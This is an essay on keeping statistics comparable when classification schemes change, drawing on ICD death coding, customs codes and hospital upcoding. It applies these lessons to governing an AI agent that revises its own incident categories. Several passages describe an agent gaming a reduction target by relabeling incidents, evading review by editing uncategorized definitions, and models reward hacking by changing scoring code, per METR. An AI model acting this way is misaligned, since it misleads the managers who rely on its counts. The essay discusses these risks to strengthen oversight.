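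Age can matter as much as country. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* found that Sweden's adoption of ICD-9 in 1987 multiplied recorded deaths from heart failure by 3.6 in the youngest third of those deaths and by 8.0 in the oldest third. Older people often die with several illnesses, so a new selection rule has more chances to change the result. A single ratio would therefore distort any comparison between age groups and would become wrong for the whole population as the population aged.

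A ratio also becomes less reliable for years further from the year of the bridge study. Wisconsin's ratio for Alzheimer's disease, 1.55, is based on deaths in 1996. Anderson and colleagues estimate a ratio of at least 1.69 for 1998. Using their estimate adjusts Wisconsin's 513 deaths to at least 867 and reduces the increase in 1999 from 47 percent to at most 35 percent.

That ratio rose with the number of deaths from presenile dementia, but the share of those deaths that moved to Alzheimer's disease may have stayed the same. It can therefore be better to adjust with those shares, called transition coefficients, than with a single ratio. If *n*ᵢ is the number of cases in old category *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of them that belongs in new category *j*, the estimated number in the new category is

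*N*ⱼ = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ.

In the company's bridge study, 100 data exposures and 100 external disclosures gave a ratio of 1.00, but that ratio is right only for the study's mix of incidents. For an earlier period with 200 data exposures but the same 300 access faults and 600 other incidents, the ratio gives an estimate of 200 external disclosures. The coefficients give 170, because 70 percent of the data exposures (140) would become external disclosures, along with 20 of the access faults and 10 of the other incidents.

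### Estimating a break without double coding

If nobody classified the same cases under both the old and new categories at the time of the revision, the best solution is often to do it afterwards. If the original descriptions are gone, or nobody knows when the classification changed, statisticians estimate the break from the series itself.

*Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* uses this model:

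log E(*O*ₜ) = log *p*ₜ + *g*(*t*) + Σₛ *d*ₛ · 1(*t* > *s*).

Here *O*ₜ is the number of deaths in year *t*, E means expected value, *p*ₜ is the population, and *g* is a smooth trend. The last term adds the same jump *d*ₛ to all years after a break at *s*, which multiplies the death rate in those years by exp(*d*ₛ).

The method has to find both the break years and the size of the jumps. For each year, it fits one straight line to the years just before and another to the years just after. If the gap between the lines is large compared with the ordinary noise in the series, the method records a jump. The threshold is high enough that a year without a break has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it.

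The method found 49 jumps in data on 13 causes of death in six European countries from 1970 to 2005. When asked about the jumps, the national statistical offices gave answers about 44 and confirmed that 42 of these came from changes in how they produced the data.

Recorded Swedish deaths from rheumatic heart disease fell to 8 percent of their previous level in 1982, after a change in coding practice, and rose fifteenfold in 1987 with the move to ICD-9. An analyst who compared only 1981 with 1988 would have missed both jumps, because they nearly cancel out (0.08 × 15.33 is about 1.2). In East Germany, several jumps occurred in 1990 and 1991, when reunification brought a complete change of coding staff. This staff change is probably the closest precedent for a company that keeps its category definitions but replaces the model that applies them.

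To correct a series, the researchers leave the most recent years unchanged and multiply each earlier figure by the factors for all the jumps after it. They used separate factors by age, sex or both for 28 of the 47 jumps they corrected, because the size of the jump differed between groups.

The high threshold prevents false alarms but misses small breaks. Bridge coding in England and Wales gave ratios of 1.06 for Hodgkin's disease and 1.08 for renal failure, and the method detected neither break. It also can't find gradual changes, such as the spread of a new death certificate through France between 1997 and 1999.

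Correcting each cause separately creates another problem. A revision moves deaths between categories without changing how many people died, but separate corrections needn't add up to zero. Van der Stegen's team therefore estimated all the jumps together. Their model for cause *j* is

*x*ⱼₜ = *y*ⱼₜ + *i*ⱼₜ + *b*ⱼ*δ*ₜ, with Σⱼ *b*ⱼ = 0,

where *x* is the cause's share of all deaths, *y* is its trend, *i* is the yearly fluctuation, and *b* is the jump. The switch *δ* is 0 before the revision and 1 after it. Without the requirement that the jumps sum to zero, the model would have added 516 deaths to the total in the Netherlands and 1,153 in Italy.

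Of 17 broad groups of causes, 13 had a statistically significant break in Italy, 7 in Canada and 3 in the Netherlands. The ratios mostly pointed in the same direction as those from Canadian and Italian bridge studies but were usually further from 1. Van der Stegen and colleagues suggest that the bridge studies may have left out the hardest certificates, which would have made the breaks look smaller. The time-series estimates could also be too large, especially in Italy, where the researchers had only three years of data under ICD-10.

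### Removing a real change by mistake

Both time-series methods assume the real trend is smooth, so a sudden real change can look like a change in classification. Suppose the company starts encrypting all payroll files in the same month the agent adopts its new scheme, and the count falls by 30 percent. A time-series correction would attribute the whole fall to the scheme and remove it from the chart. The managers might then conclude that encryption had achieved nothing. Bridge coding avoids this error because it compares two labels for the same incident.

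Asking the people who produced the data helps but doesn't always settle whether a change is real. The French office denied that a coding change explained a 6 percent drop in deaths from colorectal cancer in 2000, so the researchers didn't correct for it. But France adopted ICD-10 that year, and its own bridge study had found that the new edition lowered the count by about 3 percent. So about half the drop may have come from the new edition.

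Even a good estimate of the jump doesn't justify correcting a whole series. Van der Stegen and colleagues consider theirs valid for only a few years on either side of the revision, because the mix of causes changes over time.

### Rebuilding a long series

Demographers who study changes over half a century need a more detailed method. Barbieri, Meslé and colleagues (2026), in *Cause-of-death data series to monitor cause-specific mortality across time and space*, describe the Human Cause-of-Death Data series, which converts older deaths in 18 countries to ICD-10 categories. The longest series covers 64 years. For each country and each change of edition, a specialist works through roughly these steps:

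1. Build correspondence tables in both directions.
2. Use the tables to find the smallest groups of categories with the same total medical content in both editions.
3. Check that the death rate for each whole group runs smoothly across the revision. A jump suggests that some deaths entered or left the group, so the tables need correcting.
4. Calculate transition coefficients within each group and use them to redistribute the old deaths among the new categories.
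5. Check every rebuilt series for remaining breaks.

The groups in step 2 are the linked categories from the comparison of schemes. One group combines three ICD-9 categories (viral, acute alcoholic and chronic hepatitis) with seven ICD-10 categories.

Bridge coding provides the best coefficients for step 4. Without it, the specialist has to infer them from the tables and the numbers of deaths. In a constructed example, old categories *A* and *B* had 600 and 400 deaths in the last year of the old edition, and new categories *C* and *D* had 700 and 300 in the first year of the new one. The tables show that all of *A* belongs in *C*, while *B* contributes to both. If the underlying numbers of deaths didn't change between the two years, 100 of the deaths in *C* must have come from *B*, so the coefficients for *B* are 25 percent to *C* and 75 percent to *D*.

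Even the American bridge study needs this kind of supplement, because 45 percent of ICD-9 codes and 56 percent of ICD-10 codes had no deaths in 1996.

To check continuity, the researchers extend a smooth curve forward from the old years and another backward from the new years, then measure the gap between the curves where the two periods meet. In a rebuilt series of US deaths from disorders due to opioid use, the 80 percent confidence interval for the gap included zero, so they found no significant break. An 80 percent interval is narrower than the usual 95 percent one, so it flags more breaks, which makes sense for a check. A series that passes could still have a small break.

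Looking for jumps can also reveal mistakes. In Wisconsin's table, deaths from cervical cancer fall from 127 to 67 in one year, while deaths from cancer of the rest of the uterus rise from 59 to 141. Both ratios are close to 1, so the new edition doesn't explain the changes. Someone probably put one year's figures in the wrong rows.

The biggest weakness of the rebuilt series is that the researchers take coefficients from the years around a revision and apply them to the whole period of the old edition. For the United States, they apply coefficients from the late 1990s to deaths as far back as 1979. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the coefficients hold for the whole period without double coding throughout it, and they call their figures plausible estimates.

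Some categories remain unreliable even after this work. Fihel and Pechholdová (2017), in *Between ‘Pioneers’ of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its ‘Late Followers’*, used rebuilt series to compare Poland and the Czech Republic with France and Russia. Polish doctors and coders recorded atherosclerosis too often relative to other circulatory diseases, so the researchers combined all circulatory diseases into one category. They could no longer study heart attacks or strokes separately, but the combined figure was more useful because they could trust it.

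### The pregnancy checkbox

A metric can also stop being comparable when its categories stay the same but the form used to collect the data gains a question. The World Health Organization defines a maternal death as one that occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy. US death certificates missed many of these deaths, so the 2003 standard certificate added a checkbox for current or recent pregnancy. States adopted it at different times between 2003 and 2017, so the national rate combined counts made with and without the checkbox. The National Center for Health Statistics stopped publishing the rate after 2007.

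In *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020) used the uneven adoption of the checkbox to measure the break. They lined up the states by the number of years before or after each adopted it and looked for a jump at the moment of adoption. This regression-discontinuity design assumes that nothing else affecting maternal deaths changed abruptly at that moment. A separate regression model accounted for state, year, age, race and Hispanic origin.

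The checkbox raised the rate by an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 live births (95 percent confidence interval, 8.6 to 10.6). The researchers estimated what the national rate would have been from 1999 to 2017 if every state had used the checkbox, and if none had. After accounting for the checkbox, they found no significant change in the rate over the period, which meant that most of the widely reported increase came from adding the checkbox to the form.

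One earlier study attributed 90 percent of the increase to the checkbox and another only 31 percent, but they covered different states and years. Researchers have had data from the whole country since 2017, when the last state adopted the new certificate.

The higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate. Maternal deaths are rare, so a small share of wrongly ticked boxes can produce a large error. Suppose 80,000 women of childbearing age die in a year with 4 million births. If doctors tick the box by mistake on half a percent of their death certificates, they add 400 false maternal deaths to the count, or 10 per 100,000 births. A Texas review of 147 recorded maternal deaths found no evidence of pregnancy within 42 days of death in about half the cases. *Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk* cites a study of four states that put overreporting at 21 percent.

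Rossen and colleagues correct for both kinds of error with the formula

true deaths ≈ recorded deaths × *PVP* / *Se*,

where *PVP* is the share of recorded maternal deaths that are real and *Se* is the share of real ones that the certificates identify. If half the recorded deaths are real and the certificates find 80 percent of the real ones, a recorded rate of 20 becomes 12.5. CDC's *Maternal Mortality* shows the national rates under different assumptions about these errors. That is a sensible way to publish a metric whose error rate nobody knows exactly.

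The effect of the checkbox also varied widely by age and place. It roughly tripled the number of recorded maternal deaths overall but multiplied those among women aged 40 and over by more than 14. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording* reports that a checkbox raised the rate from 9 to 22 per 100,000 births in the US states studied and from 55 to 82 in Taiwan. Applying the US ratio to Taiwan's old rate would have given 134.

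Officials resumed publication with the 2018 data and changed the method again. According to *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates*, they now apply the checkbox only to people aged 10 to 44, because it was less accurate at older ages. This probably improves the figures but creates another break in the series.

None of this shows that maternal health in the United States is fine. *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* reports that recorded rates kept rising from 2018 to 2019, after every state had adopted the checkbox. Adding the checkbox also doesn't explain why Black women and American Indian and Alaska Native women die at higher rates than white women.

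### New software, same edition

England and Wales have used ICD-10 since 2001, but changes in coding software have more than once made their cause-of-death statistics less comparable over time. The Office for National Statistics' *Impact of the Implementation of IRIS Software* (2014) describes a test on 38,718 deaths from 2012. The new software raised the number of deaths attributed to infectious diseases by 4.9 percent and to dementia by 7.1 percent. The office tested the next major change, in 2020, on 42,413 deaths from 2017, and the number attributed to infectious diseases fell by 19.8 percent, from 430 to 345.

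These breaks came from updates to ICD-10's rules and index that arrived with the software. Before 2014, the index gave "chest infection" a code that the rules did not allow as a consequence of dementia. If a certificate mentioned both, the software selected the infection as the underlying cause. The updated index gave chest infections a different code, which the rules do allow as a consequence of dementia, so the software selected dementia instead. The number of certificates mentioning dementia did not change. The fall in infections in 2020 came mainly from a change that attributed more deaths involving sepsis to an earlier serious illness.

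Overall agreement would have been a poor warning of either break. More than 95 percent of deaths stayed in the same ICD chapter in 2014, and more than 98 percent did in 2020, even though the number of deaths classified as infections fell by almost a fifth in 2020.

The 2020 results also list a ratio that contradicts its definition. The Office for National Statistics defines the comparability ratio as the count from the old software divided by the count from the new software. But the ratio it lists for infections, 0.8, is 345 divided by 430, which is new divided by old. Someone who relied on the definition would divide the old figures by 0.8 when they should multiply. Recalculating at least one ratio from the raw counts before applying any of them would reveal the mismatch.

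More of these breaks are likely as machine learning takes over work people used to do. Popular Science's *Machine learning is finally helping us track COVID deaths faster* reports that before an upgrade, US software could code only about 70 to 75 percent of death certificates automatically, and staff coded the rest by hand. When software takes over some of those remaining certificates, people no longer code all of the most difficult cases.

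### Hospital statistics after October 2015

US hospitals and clinics switched to ICD-10-CM on October 1, 2015. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* examined 3.4 billion diagnoses from 2010 to 2017 and found no large changes in the World Health Organization's broad chapters. It detected small changes in 11 of 17 chapters, but with so much data even a trivial change can be statistically significant.

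Narrower categories did worse. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* examined hospital stays for injuries among adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states. Recorded rates of traumatic brain injury, firearm injuries and drowning rose at the switch, while some other rates fell. The study used segmented regression, which fits a trend before a known date and allows both its level and its slope to change afterwards:

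*y*ₜ = *α* + *βt* + *γA*ₜ + *λ*(*t* − *T*)*A*ₜ.

Here *T* is the date of the switch, and *A* is 0 before it and 1 after. The jump is *γ*, and the change in slope is *λ*.

The count of opioid-related hospital stays, a closely watched measure, went through the same switch. Suppose a state had 1,000 of these stays in the third quarter of 2015 and expected 1,030 in the fourth, but recorded 1,180. The regression would estimate the jump at 150 stays. If the new codes identify more opioid-related stays, the real number might even have fallen. But if the state had just started a treatment program, critics could still cite the 150 extra stays as evidence that the program failed.

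A series that didn't go through the switch can help identify a coding break. Death certificates had used ICD-10 since 1999, so the change in hospital coding didn't affect counts of opioid deaths. If hospital stays jumped in October 2015 and deaths didn't, a coding break becomes more likely. It isn't certain, because better emergency treatment could reduce deaths while hospital stays increased. Classifying a sample of the hospital records under both editions would give a much clearer answer.

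### Monitoring an agent's categories

A company can use a fixed set of past incidents to detect breaks that its live counts would hide. The Office for National Statistics does something similar with deaths. Its *Cause of death coding in mortality statistics, software changes* describes a test of the 2022 software on 42,413 deaths from 2017, evidently the same sample as in 2020. Reusing the sample also let the office compare the 2022 software directly with the pre-2020 version.

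The incident desk's agent should reclassify its fixed set whenever anyone changes the scheme, the model, its instructions or its search functions. It should also do this every month, in case a supplier has changed something without announcing it. The incidents in the set never change, so any shift in their labels must come from the classification.

Repeated runs of the unchanged system show how many labels change by chance. If that is about 6 of 100 data exposures, the standard deviation is about 2.4. If 8 labels change after an update, there is little reason to worry, but if 15 change, somebody should read those incidents before the next monthly figure comes out. (The company can use the same runs to calculate Reynolds's measure of taxonomy drift.)

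A fixed set gradually goes out of date. The British sample of 2017 deaths included none from COVID-19, so it couldn't show how the 2022 software handled the disease. The company should add a new batch of incidents each year and report its results separately, so that the original batch remains comparable. It should also keep the set out of the agent's training examples and acceptance tests. Otherwise the agent might learn to label those incidents consistently while similar ones change category.

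When a revision does change a published metric, the chart needs a visible break marker. The marker should give the date, the two editions, the model used for each, and the comparability ratio with its margin of error. For a period after the revision, the company should also publish the old and new series side by side. In a constructed example, three months might look like this:

| Month | Data exposures, March scheme | External disclosures, new scheme | Ratio |
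|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| July | 21 | 21 | 1.00 |
| August | 40 | 34 | 0.85 |

In August, data exposures almost doubled, and the new series understated the increase because about 30 percent of data exposures no longer count as external disclosures. A manager who had seen only the June and July figures might have concluded that the two categories were interchangeable. Publishing both series gives the company the continuous double coding that Barbieri and colleagues lack for deaths, so it can check whether its ratio or coefficients stay stable before applying them to older figures.

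A full year of both series is a reasonable minimum if incidents are seasonal. The company should keep both series going longer if a target or an alarm still depends on the old one.

None of this is practical if the published categories change every week. The company can let the agent revise its working scheme at any time but report from a separate edition that changes only on a scheduled date. Statistics Netherlands' *Cause of death* describes a similar delay. Starting in 2021, a coding guideline moved cardiac arrests without a stated cause from cardiovascular disease to unknown causes. The office postponed the change until the end of 2022 to keep its figures comparable with earlier years.

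A fixed reporting edition also prevents errors from building up. If the company adjusted its series after each of twelve monthly revisions, and each ratio had an independent standard error of 3 percent, the combined standard error would be about 10 percent (√12 × 3). With one scheduled update a year, the company can classify the same incidents under the old and new reporting editions and use a single ratio with a standard error of 3 percent.

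## Deciding who may approve a revision

The incident desk's agent can revise its working scheme at any time, but somebody has to decide which revisions reach the reporting edition and the rules that depend on it. Health and customs authorities have long had procedures for such decisions. These procedures are far too slow for an agent, but most of their steps guard against a particular kind of damage, and a company that skips a step should know what damage it is risking.

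### How the ICD changes

The World Health Organization (WHO) lets anyone propose a change to ICD-11. Under WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), proposers give their full name and affiliation, declare any conflict of interest, and explain the change in about 500 words, citing published evidence. Someone who wants a new code should say how coders would classify the same cases without it. If the change would affect statistics, the proposer also has to analyze the effect, including how many cases it involves.

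A medical and scientific committee and separate groups for mortality and morbidity review the proposals. The Classification and Statistics Advisory Committee oversees the process and tries to reach a consensus, and WHO makes the final decision. The more a change could disturb statistics, the less often WHO allows it:

| Change | How often it can take effect |
|---|---|
| Additions to the index | At any time |
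| Detailed codes below the level of international reporting | Every year |
| Four- and five-character codes | Every five years |
| Coding rules for mortality and morbidity | Every ten years |

The ten-year interval for coding rules fits the evidence from US deaths in 1996, where changes in selection rules caused many of the largest breaks.

WHO also favors leaving a condition where it is when it could reasonably belong in two places. For example, eye injuries stayed with other injuries despite a suggestion to move them to the chapter on eye diseases. An agent that reorganizes its scheme whenever a new arrangement fits slightly better would usually fail this test.

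Nobody may change what an existing code means. If a concept is out of date, the proposer has to ask WHO to retire it, add a new one, or both, much as Cimino recommended for medical vocabularies. Each release has a version identifier, which countries report along with their codes, and WHO publishes tables of the differences from the previous version.

Exclusions are a weak point in this system because an exclusion can move every case of a disease out of a category, yet WHO rates adding or removing one as a minor change and leaves it to its own staff rather than a committee. Dx Revision Watch's *A round up of updates on ICD-11* reports that WHO approved exclusions for chronic fatigue syndrome and related conditions under "bodily distress disorder", a psychiatric diagnosis. The diagnosis kept its code, but coders now have to put those patients elsewhere. The same site describes a freeze on changes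 to ICD-11's codes, during which people could still propose new exclusions. Under a freeze like that, a rule that cites a code could come to cover different cases even though the code stays valid.

### The cost of careful review

On February 28 each year, WHO collects the proposals that need review. Experts comment in two rounds, and the committee decides in October. WHO then allows at least six months for translation and three for dissemination, and it publishes releases at the end of September, so a proposal that meets the February 2027 deadline apparently could not take effect before January 2029. National adoption takes longer still. *Application Processes for International Classification of Disease (ICD)-11 Update and Revision Proposals* estimates that it takes up to two or three years in English-speaking countries and five or six in others, which have to translate the changes.

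Open proposals also create a lot of work. Stanfill (2023), who represents health information managers on two of the groups involved, reports that the network around WHO had processed 17,300 proposals for ICD-11. The medical and scientific committee made recommendations on 56 in 2023, twice its previous rate. At that rate, it would need more than 300 years to get through 17,300, so most proposals evidently didn't go through this committee. The statistics committee's workload also surged in 2023, when it began voting on changes to the reference guide. In 2024, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) was helping to improve that committee's approval process, according to AIHW's *ICD-11 Stakeholder Update* (2024).

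An agent that makes five edits each working day would make 56 in less than three weeks. WHO corrects spelling mistakes continuously and has experts review only changes that could move cases from one category to another. A company can't copy WHO's committees, but it can sort proposals the same way so that most don't need a committee's review.

### The American code freeze

The United States maintains its own clinical version of the ICD through the ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee. Find-A-Code's *ICD-10-CM updates announced! Well, sort of* (2016) explains that the committee only advises. The director of the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the administrator of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) make the decisions. NCHS is responsible for diagnosis codes and CMS for inpatient hospital procedure codes.

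Before the switch to ICD-10-CM, the government stopped most updates to the old and new codes. The last regular update came on October 1, 2011, and after that the government added codes only for new diseases and technologies. This let hospitals and software companies prepare for codes that stayed mostly the same. AAPC's *Welcome a Partial Code Freeze as You Prepare for ICD-10* quotes the American Health Information Management Association, which argued that changes late in the preparations would only add cost and complexity.

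But a freeze tied to a deadline lasts longer when the deadline slips. Congress postponed the switch to ICD-10 from October 2014 to October 2015, and the *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee* page gives October 1, 2016, as the end of the freeze, after five years without regular updates. The delayed changes then came all at once, including some 3,651 new inpatient procedure codes for fiscal year 2017, according to AHA's *New ICD-10 diagnosis codes released* (2016).

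The incident desk needs a short freeze for the same reason. If the agent keeps revising its scheme during a bridge study, the results will describe a scheme it no longer uses. A freeze of a week or two should be enough when an agent does the classifying, and the company should set a date when the freeze ends unless someone extends it.

### Emergency codes for COVID-19

WHO keeps some ICD-10 codes in reserve so that a new disease can be coded before the next annual update. In early 2020, it used one of them, U07.1, for COVID-19 confirmed by a laboratory test. It soon added U07.2 for cases that doctors diagnosed without such a test. The United States started using U07.1 on April 1, 2020, instead of waiting for the October update. ICD-11 also reserves codes, with one block for international emergencies and another for individual countries.

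A reserved code is a fairly safe emergency change because it doesn't alter the definition of any existing category. WHO's April 2020 instruction for selecting the cause of death went further. In the Dutch data that Harteloh reclassified, it nearly doubled the deaths attributed to COVID-19. Health authorities may have needed that instruction, but its effect shows why an emergency procedure should treat new categories and new selection rules separately.

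The incident desk could reserve a "provisional" category for incidents like the payroll file that an employee pasted into an outside AI service. The agent would put such incidents there immediately, and a human would see all of them until somebody decided whether they count as data exposures. The category should expire after about a month, because otherwise it could become another "other" category whose contents nobody has agreed on.

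### Why tariff law uses two bodies

The WCO gives much longer notice. Its *Amending the HS* explains that a change often begins with a request from a company to its government. If the government agrees, it sends a proposal to a review subcommittee, which may discuss it at several meetings. The Harmonized System Committee then has to approve it by a two-thirds majority. At the end of the review cycle, the approved changes go to the WCO's Council as a package. Governments then have six months to enter reservations and another two years to prepare.

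The two years allow time for the work that earlier sections described, such as correspondence tables, and for new laws, translations, databases and training. They also give WTO members time to negotiate over tariff commitments that the new edition might impair.

Companies complain about the pace because their products change faster than the categories. The next edition was due in 2027 but will take effect in 2028. Its preparation took six years, according to WCO's *HSC Provisionally Adopts the Recommendation for HS 2028 Amendments at 75th Session* (2025), partly because the pandemic prevented in-person meetings. Even with long notice, not everyone switches on time. WCO's *Position of Contracting Parties to the Harmonized System Convention* (2026) shows that 121 of 163 parties had reported using the 2022 edition by February 2026. Another 26 had not replied, so the real number may be higher.

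For urgent needs, the Council can recommend new national categories at its annual sessions, but governments decide whether and when to adopt them. Guatemala began applying a 2024 recommendation on hazardous chemicals and pesticides in August 2024, New Zealand in January 2025, India in May 2025 and Norway in January 2026. For most parties, the WCO lists no date for any version of that recommendation. This procedure is quick, but it lets categories differ between countries, and the Harmonized System is useful because its categories are uniform.

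The WCO can revise the categories but not the tariff commitments that refer to them. Those fall under the WTO, where any member can object to a rewritten schedule. Suppose two-thirds of the Harmonized System Committee votes to put two products with different duties into one category. A country that voted against the change may have to use the new category, but the vote doesn't cancel other countries' tariff commitments on its exports.

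This separation makes technical decisions easier. If a vote on categories could also change duties, governments would also negotiate tariffs at every meeting. A government that wanted a higher duty on dietary supplements would have a strong reason to classify them as foods rather than medicines. It may still have that reason, since the same governments belong to both organizations, but other countries get a second chance to object when it rewrites its schedule.

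The price is delay, because the customs categories change first and the commitments may follow years later.

A company can divide the work in the same way. The team that runs the agent controls the scheme, and the person responsible for the reporting rule decides whether the rule may switch to a new edition. That person can keep the rule on the March scheme until they are satisfied that a human would still receive the right incidents, but they can't block a useful new category.

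### Choices and their costs

The three procedures differ on most of the questions that a company has to settle:

| | ICD-11 | US clinical codes | Harmonized System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Anyone | Anyone | Member governments |
| Who decides | WHO, on committees' advice | Heads of NCHS and CMS | Two-thirds of a committee, then the Council |
| Regular changes | Yearly to every ten years, by type | Yearly | Every five or six years |
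| Notice | At least three months for minor changes | About six months in 2016 | Two and a half years |
| Urgent cases | Reserved codes | Updates outside the usual cycle | Non-binding recommendations |

Letting anyone propose revisions brings in people who notice errors that the maintainers miss, but someone has to review the proposals. The World Customs Organization (WCO) leaves most of that reviewing to governments, so a company with a good idea needs a government willing to support it. A single decision-maker can act quickly, while a vote or a consensus protects people who would lose from a change. Long notice gives everyone time to rewrite their rules, but until the revision takes effect, new products and diseases have to go into categories that don't suit them.

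An agent can produce a correspondence table and an impact analysis in minutes, so there is little excuse for proposing a revision without them. But a person still needs just as much time to understand how the revision affects a rule.

### When the classifier gains from the result

WHO asks proposers about conflicts of interest because some proposers benefit from a change. The problem is more serious when the people who assign the categories also earn money from them. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount per stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. The hospital chooses the diagnosis codes that determine the group. Choosing codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies is called upcoding.

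Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) examines a 1988 Medicare reform. Medicare had paid more for patients who had complications or were over 69. When it dropped the age criterion, prices changed for diagnosis groups that covered 43 percent of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by recording patients under the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with those diagnoses or treated them more intensively.

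Silverman and Skinner's *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004) compares how hospitals coded pneumonia and other respiratory infections between 1989 and 1996. The share of these patients coded into the highest-paying group rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that remained nonprofit, 23 points in those that remained for-profit, and 37 points in those that converted to for-profit. Better record-keeping or sicker patients could explain part of the increase, but they are a less convincing explanation for the large differences between types of owner.

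Exact criteria don't solve the problem if the person measuring benefits from the result. Since 2003, German hospitals have received more money for premature babies whose birth weight falls below certain thresholds. In *What Explains DRG Upcoding in Neonatology?*, Jürges and Köberlein (2015) used birth records from before and after the change to look for weights that hospitals had shifted below a threshold. They estimate that hospitals put at least 12,000 babies in too low a weight category and received more than €100 million extra. The shifts were more common at thresholds where the payment rose more.

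These hospitals could misuse the categories but not rewrite them, whereas an agent that maintains its own scheme can do both. Suppose the incident desk has 100 data exposures a month and managers tell its agent to reduce them by 20 percent. The agent can meet the target by relabeling 20 of them as "permission error". It may also have a defensible reason, such as sending each incident to the team that can fix it, and someone who reads only that reason might well approve the change.

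METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models had changed tests or scoring code to get better results. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another set of tasks. METR thought the rates differed because o3 could see the full scoring code in the first set. The counts include other kinds of cheating, such as finding the expected answer, and they come from programming tasks rather than category schemes. They also describe a model from early 2025, so they don't show how often a current agent would cheat. Still, the findings give a company good reason to keep scoring rules where the agent can't edit them.

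A declaration of interest means little for an agent, but the company can write one for it. Every proposed revision should come with a list of the targets and scores that people use to judge the agent, with the value of each under the old and new schemes. If an edit would reduce recorded data exposures by 20 percent on the same incidents, the approver should see that before reading the agent's justification.

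The approver may also have a conflict of interest. A manager whose bonus depends on the incident count shouldn't decide what counts as an incident. CMS is in a somewhat similar position, since it decides on procedure codes and also runs Medicare, which uses those codes when paying hospitals. Public meetings and published codes make it easier for others to notice if the agency favors its own budget, but they don't remove the conflict.

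### Experts who approve an agent's proposals

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, outline a procedure in which agents propose changes and people approve them. It has four steps:

1. Agents record concepts that the current ontology doesn't contain.
2. The system proposes an extension when the same unknown concept keeps coming up.
3. Experts in the field review the proposal.
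4. The system adds approved extensions and records where they came from.

Tuan and Sanyal haven't built this part of their platform yet, so there are no results on how many proposals the experts would receive or how often they would reject one. The second step is still useful because it prevents a single odd incident from producing a new category.

The steps cover only additions. In a scheme that puts each case in exactly one category, every case placed in a new category would otherwise have gone into an existing one. The expert therefore needs to see both the new category's definition and which existing categories would lose cases.

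Approval by an expert doesn't guarantee that a definition will improve the agent's work. In an experiment by Tuan and Sanyal, models answered questions with and without an ontology in their instructions. The ontology helped a good deal on average, especially with Vietnamese banking and insurance. But on a question about the "combined ratio", a standard measure of an insurer's costs relative to its premiums, the score for correct terminology fell from 0.81 to 0.50. The researchers suspect that the added text displaced what the model already knew. The result comes from one question with three runs per condition, and the model received a whole ontology rather than one definition. Still, an insurance expert could approve every line of such an ontology while being unable to predict the drop, so the company has to test a revision as well as read it.

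Logical checks can't replace the expert either. Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, point out that a consistent update can still be factually wrong or lead to unacceptable actions. For example, the incident desk's new scheme is consistent, but under it the reporting rule no longer covers the payroll folder.

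Their paper is a joint statement by researchers and industry representatives who met in Crete in November 2026. They agree that people should be able to supervise, correct and override agents, but they leave open which ontology changes a company can delegate to language models, which decisions need human approval, and how to organize that approval on a large scale. They note that companies rarely have the governance structures of a standards organization.

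### Does slow approval forfeit the benefit?

One objection to human approval is that an agent's revisions are valuable because they are quick. In EvoOntology's tests, revision clearly improved the answers. If every edit had to wait for a committee, the agent would keep giving worse answers for weeks.

Reviewing every edit can also take more time than the reviewer has. Suppose the agent makes 100 edits a month and each takes 20 minutes to review carefully, or about 33 hours in total. If the reviewer has only 20 hours a month, 40 edits will be waiting after the first month and 240 after six. At that point, the reviewer will probably either approve edits without reading them or stop the agent from revising anything.

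Separate editions make this objection much weaker. The agent can use a new category for its own analysis on the day it creates it, while the reporting rule stays on the March scheme. The only drawbacks of delay are then that the company waits longer for an improved rule and pays to classify incidents twice. If the rule already works, the improvement may be small.

The company can also review edits together. If the agent makes 50 edits between two reporting editions, the reviewer can compare the two editions and read the incidents that the rule would start or stop covering, instead of reading 50 explanations. The work then depends on how many such incidents there are, so edits that cancel each other out don't add to it.

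Reviewing edits in batches makes it harder to find the one that caused a problem. If a single edit is responsible, the company can apply half of them, see whether the problem appears, and repeat with the half that contains the faulty edit. For 50 edits, this takes about six rounds. This search may fail if two edits cause the problem only in combination.

### Reviewing only the categories that a rule names

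A company might reduce the work further by reviewing only edits to categories that a rule names. This is simple and easy to automate, but it misses too many edits that need review. The reporting rule names "data exposure", so a person would approve changes to that category, and the agent would be free to change the rest.

The March definition of an access fault is an account or permission that worked incorrectly "without putting protected data at risk". If the agent deletes those last six words to shorten the definition, the open payroll folder will fit the definitions of both "access fault" and "data exposure", and the agent may start to call it an access fault. The reporting rule would then no longer cover the folder, even though the definition of "data exposure" hasn't changed.

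The agent can produce the same effect without editing the category that a rule names. If it adds a new category, "misconfigured storage", it may put open folders there, and nobody will review them because no rule names that category yet. The agent could also remove salary data from the register of protected data, or change the search function it uses to find definitions.

The same test would also send harmless edits to the reviewer. For example, correcting a typing error in the definition of "data exposure" changes the text of a named category without moving any incidents into or out of it.

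It is better to decide by what an edit does than by where it is. Let *T* be the old categories that a rule covers and *T*′ the new ones it would cover after the edit. The company classifies its test incidents under both schemes and collects

*M* = {*x* : exactly one of "*s*(*x*) is in *T*" and "*s*′(*x*) is in *T*′" is true}.

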